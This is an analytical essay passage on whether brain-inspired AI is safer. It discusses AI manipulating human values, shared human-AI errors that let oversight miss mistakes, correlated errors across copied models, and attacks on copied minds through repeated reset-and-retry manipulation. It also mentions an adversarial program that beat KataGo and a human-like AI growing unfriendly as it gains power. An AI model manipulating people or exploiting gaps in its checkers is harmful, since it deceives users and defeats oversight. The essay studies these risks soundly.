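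If Dai is right, an AI could do harm while sincerely trying to help. It might give people new powers or temptations faster than their moral thinking can adapt. It might also, in effect, search for adversarial examples to people's values while trying to work out what they most want. Somebody else's AI could search for such examples on purpose. Dai thinks attacking would be easier than defending, because an attacker can check whether the target's views have changed, while a defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful information.

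One of Dai's examples is a computer game that has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient. Someone must decide whether it is acceptable to switch the game off, and whether saving it first helps if nobody ever plans to resume it. Human instincts developed in a world without such choices, so we have little reason to trust those instincts here.

It is less clear what it would mean for the instinct to be wrong. As one commenter objected, an altered photograph can be compared with the original, but a value has no obvious equivalent. Dai had no definitive answer, but suggested that values people learned in familiar situations, or can justify by careful reflection, are less arbitrary than whatever their minds produce far outside those situations.

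Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student working on AI safety, thought the analogy was weaker than it seems. He agreed that people's quick judgements of value could be badly wrong in unfamiliar conditions. But he argued that people can also reason explicitly and know the limits of their knowledge, so they should be able to detect when they face something like an adversarial example.

Dai replied that explicit reasoning probably has adversarial examples too, in the form of arguments that are extremely persuasive but wrong. Intuition and reasoning can check each other, and people feel confused when the two disagree. But both can also err in the same direction, as when people reason their way to what they already wanted to believe. Dai doubted that this check would hold against a very capable opponent. Shah agreed on balance, but pointed out that explicit reasoning has worked far outside the environment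 in which humans evolved, whereas networks fail on inputs very close to their training data.

The vision experiments support Shah's contrast, at least for ordinary networks. Changes that people can't see can fool these networks, while dramatic effects on people begin only when the changes are visible. The experiments on judgement give Dai more support. People who took a chatbot's bad advice about funds had faced only a fluent, ordinary argument about fees, and the chess players who missed the shorter win believed they were looking for alternatives. People can detect trouble by reasoning when a situation feels unfamiliar, but a good manipulator makes it feel ordinary. But none of these experiments measured how large the sensible region is, so Dai's claim that it is small is still a guess.

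Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, accepted that some inputs make people behave badly and asked what else the analogy contributes. He thought the details of the problem and the available solutions were quite different from those in machine-learning security. For humans, he thought the solutions include studying which pressures corrupt people's values, and changing institutions, policies and the default settings of potentially manipulative technologies. Dai answered that the analogy should make researchers trust human judgement much less. Christiano described the remaining disagreement as a mild one about which problems deserve more work.

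Christiano's doubt seems reasonable as a view about research priorities, but the analogy matters more for brain-inspired AI. Every developer must deal with the weaknesses of the people an AI serves. A developer who models an AI on people may also build those weaknesses into it, where standard machine learning attacks and defences would apply to them.

### Shared blind spots

A machine with no more flaws than a person could still make oversight worse. Suppose an AI and its human checker each err on 10% of cases. They err together on 1% of cases if their errors are independent, and on 5.5% if their error consistency, κ, is 0.5, by the same formula as for two radiologists reading one scan.

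A brain-inspired design must therefore gain enough accuracy to make up for the overlap. When κ is 0.5, the checker misses 55% of the AI's errors instead of 10%. The AI's error rate would then have to fall from 10% to about 1.8% to keep the number of uncaught errors the same. If the new design only halved the error rate, to 5%, a developer who measured the AI alone would see a clear improvement, but the share of cases with an uncaught error would rise from 1% to 2.75%.

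These figures assume that the checker catches every error the two do not share. In practice, a disagreement shows that someone is wrong, but not who. When their errors are independent, the checker can catch more of them, but the two also have more disagreements to settle, 180 in every 1,000 cases compared with 90 when κ is 0.5.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives a general version for software. Let b(x) be the probability that a builder introduces a certain flaw in task x, and t(x) the probability that a tester misses it. If their failures on any given task are otherwise unrelated, the flaw escapes with probability

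E[b] · E[t] + Cov(b, t)

The covariance is positive when the same tasks are hard for both. Ghanem stresses that independence is a property of a pair, so a tester may be independent of one builder but not of another. A brain-inspired model might therefore add little when paired with a human checker, but be useful for checking an ordinary AI whose errors are less humanlike.

Systems developed separately do not necessarily fail independently. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 independently developed versions of a program through a million tests each. The versions failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

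People and current AI models already share many errors, although nobody built these models to imitate a brain. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested both on 3,957 questions relevant to oversight, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. The most common answer among three people was right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right 65.3%. Both were wrong on 22.0% of the questions, compared with the 13.0% expected if their errors were independent.

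The errors of two different models overlapped even more, with a correlation of 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini, compared with 0.41 between people and the models. A person was therefore a more useful second opinion than another model. People were right on 12.7% of the questions where Sonnet was wrong. But Shi and colleagues had chosen tasks on which both people and models make mistakes. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used different tasks and GPT-5-mini, and found that people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions.

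Some overlap between human and AI errors probably arises because certain cases are hard for everybody. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared diagnoses in 150 cases. In eight of them, all five AI systems gave a leading diagnosis that differed from the reference answer, and in seven of those eight, every physician response differed from it too. Some of the reference answers may also have been wrong.

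Amoei and colleagues suggest a further cause. Models trained on human-written medical text may absorb the shortcuts that mislead clinicians. They caution that a clinician and a model can both show "anchoring" and still fail on different patients, so hospitals would have to compare errors case by case. In their example, a clinician errs on 9.5% of 1,000 cases and a model on 7.5%. If the errors were independent, both would err on the same case 0.71% of the time, but the hospital finds that this happens 1.5% of the time.

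Showing that errors do not overlap takes far more data. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if it and the clinician are both wrong on more than, say, 1.2 times as many cases as expected if their errors were independent. At the error rates in their example, a pair with independent errors would clearly pass this test in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000.

How much human and machine errors overlap also depends on how people and machines work together. In Shi and colleagues' study, people who saw three candidate answers from Sonnet had an accuracy of 20.6% on the questions it got wrong, compared with 36.7% for people without help. This was not a controlled comparison, but an analysis of 58 cases cited by Amoei and colleagues points the same way. In that analysis, a model repeated all of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second,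 and 3% of the time when it answered first. An AI whose weaknesses are very unlike a human's can therefore still share its checker's errors if one copies the other.

The kind of help an AI gives affects how appropriately people trust it. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that people checking facts relied too heavily on an AI assistant when they saw its explanation, confidence and verdict. Their trust was more appropriate when they saw only search results and evidence.

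It is also hard to use the differences between human and AI errors to make better decisions. Shi and colleagues tested rules for choosing between the human's answer and the AI's across 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and human–AI pairing. Even with the best rule for each combination, accuracy was on average 0.3 percentage points lower than that of the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. Xu and colleagues gained 0.4 points over the AI alone. This somewhat weakens the objection to human-like AI, because losing a second opinion matters less if nobody knows when to follow it. Where a missed error would be very harmful, though, an organisation could send every disagreement to another expert, which would make the differences in errors very useful.

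### Errors that people can foresee

Human-like errors may at least be easier to predict, which would let people avoid using a machine where it is likely to fail. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) studied how people generalise from a model's answers to what else it can do. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse on the questions people chose to give them, because people had misjudged what those models could do.

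However, people may not adjust their behaviour much in response to strange errors. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI tool made errors on either easy or hard tasks. The researchers expected people to rely less on a tool that failed at easy tasks, but found no significant difference. In an exploratory analysis, the effect appeared only among participants who rarely read or watched anything about AI. The experiment is only indirect evidence, because it measured how much people wanted to use the tool, not how well they could predict its mistakes.

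Foreseeing an error is also different from catching it. A supervisor who knows about anchoring can remove irrelevant numbers from a file before anyone reads it, which protects both the person and the machine. But if the number stays in, the supervisor may well find the machine's biased estimate reasonable. People would not expect mild glass blur to harm a vision-language model more than a drastic change in brightness, but a person looking at the picture might spot the wrong answer at once. Human-like flaws are therefore easier to manage when they are well known and a procedure can prevent them, but more dangerous when safety depends on someone noticing a bad answer.

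### Copies, speed and unlimited attempts

Groups of people can correct individual errors partly because their members differ. Suppose n forecasters are equally accurate and unbiased, and the errors of any two have correlation r. Averaging their forecasts is then as good as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1) · r)

independent forecasters. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with about 0.1 to 0.3 between people in earlier research. At 0.77, three models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, and adding more could never raise this above 1.3. At a correlation of 0.2, three people are worth 2.1, and a large crowd nearly five.

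If exact copies of one mind receive the same input and respond in the same way, their judgments have a correlation of 1, so a million copies provide only one independent judgment. Baldi and Segerie note that developers can duplicate AI systems quickly and exactly, which is impossible with brains. A systematic error that does limited damage in one person could then occur in every copy at once. This problem affects any widely used AI, and it may be getting worse. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities rise. Using a few different brain-inspired designs might help, though adding copies of the same design would not.

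A copied mind is also easier to attack than the original. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research non-profit FAR.AI, suggests that people may have adversarial examples too, and that these may be harder to find only because human experiments are expensive and the brain is a black box. A digital copy would remove both obstacles. Anyone with full access to it could compute its gradients, try a manipulation, reset its memory and try again.

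Suppose each attempt at persuasion has an independent one-in-a-million chance of success. The chance that at least one attempt works is 0.01% after 100 attempts on a person, but 63% after a million attempts on a machine copy of that person's brain. The copy could match the person neuron for neuron and still be far less robust in practice. Some apparent human robustness may therefore come from the difficulty of experimenting on people, which engineers cannot transfer to a machine by copying the brain.

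Developers could run the same million tests before releasing the copy and train away the weaknesses they find, which they can't do with a person. But a defender has to find nearly all of the serious weaknesses, while an attacker needs to find only one. High ability is not enough protection either. The FAR.AI essay describes a program that beat a superhuman version of KataGo, an AI that plays the board game Go, in 97% of games. The program was trained with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

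Running a human-like mind at high speed would weaken another of its advantages, which is that people can understand it. The roadmap lists three reasons from the philosopher Nick Bostrom why a detailed brain simulation might be safer than other routes to general AI. People and the simulation could understand each other, it would share human motives and values, and the enormous scanning effort would give society time to prepare. Mineault and colleagues find flaws in all three. People may not be able to follow a mind that runs much faster than theirs. Human motives include aggression and the pursuit of power. Early, rougher simulations might speed up work on later ones, leaving less time to prepare. At 1,000 times human speed, a simulated person would live through about 19 years during a one-week safety review. No human has experienced anything similar, so ordinary human behaviour is a poor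 guide to what that person would be like afterwards.

Power raises a similar problem. Issawiki quotes an online comment arguing that people are friendly largely because they need to cooperate with others of similar power, and that friendliness often breaks down when someone gains much more. If so, a faithful imitation of a human would become unfriendly as its power grew, even if nobody manipulated it. The comment cites no evidence, and people differ a great deal in how they use power. Still, Baldi and Segerie argue that human intelligence is not safe by itself and relies on several layers of defence, including upbringing, mutual monitoring, law and enforcement. A copied brain may retain the innate layer, but its developers would have to supply the others.

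Dai has suggested having simulated people live together in a familiar, supportive virtual environment, out of reach of manipulators. An AI would treat the conclusions they reached after long reflection as its ultimate standard. Running such a simulation seems impractical, so the AI would use what it learned from real people as a temporary guide to what the simulated people would conclude. The proposal takes human fragility seriously by trying to keep people in conditions where they behave sensibly. However, the AI would have to predict the conclusions of an imaginary society, and nobody could check its predictions directly.

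### Which alternative to compare with

All these objections compare brain-inspired AI with an ideal. Mineault and colleagues reply that simulations need only be safer than other paths to general AI to be an improvement. *Bounded Alignment* (Minai, 2025) makes a related argument: expectations of AI safety should draw much more on animal and especially human intelligence, because it is the only general intelligence that exists. Both are right to reject perfection as the standard, since no design would meet it.

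But a relative standard can also count against copying the brain, because the brain has to be compared with the best available alternative. In vision, that alternative is adversarial training, and imitating a robust teacher added very little to it in the roadmap's own simulations. For general AI, the main alternative is the large language model. Language models already learn from human text and can discuss their answers in ordinary language, which gives them part of the mutual understanding that Bostrom hoped to get from simulated brains. A simulation would therefore improve less on these models than on a truly alien mind.

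A safer design also helps little if it arrives after developers have built and deployed the alternatives. The roadmap cites a workshop that judged brain emulation to be potentially neuroscience's most valuable contribution to AI safety, but also its least feasible.

The comparison should also account for how much harm an error does. The FAR.AI essay sets a deliberately low bar: a system is robust enough if nobody can practically exploit it to cause a catastrophe. A system could meet this bar even if an attacker could trick it into giving up 10% more in a trade, or divert most of its resources for a while without lasting harm. Most inherited visual illusions would easily pass this test. Susceptibility to persuasive but wrong arguments might not, if the AI controls something that people cannot restore afterwards. A brain-inspired camera system for a car could therefore be a sensible choice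 even if a simulated person in charge of a power grid would not be.
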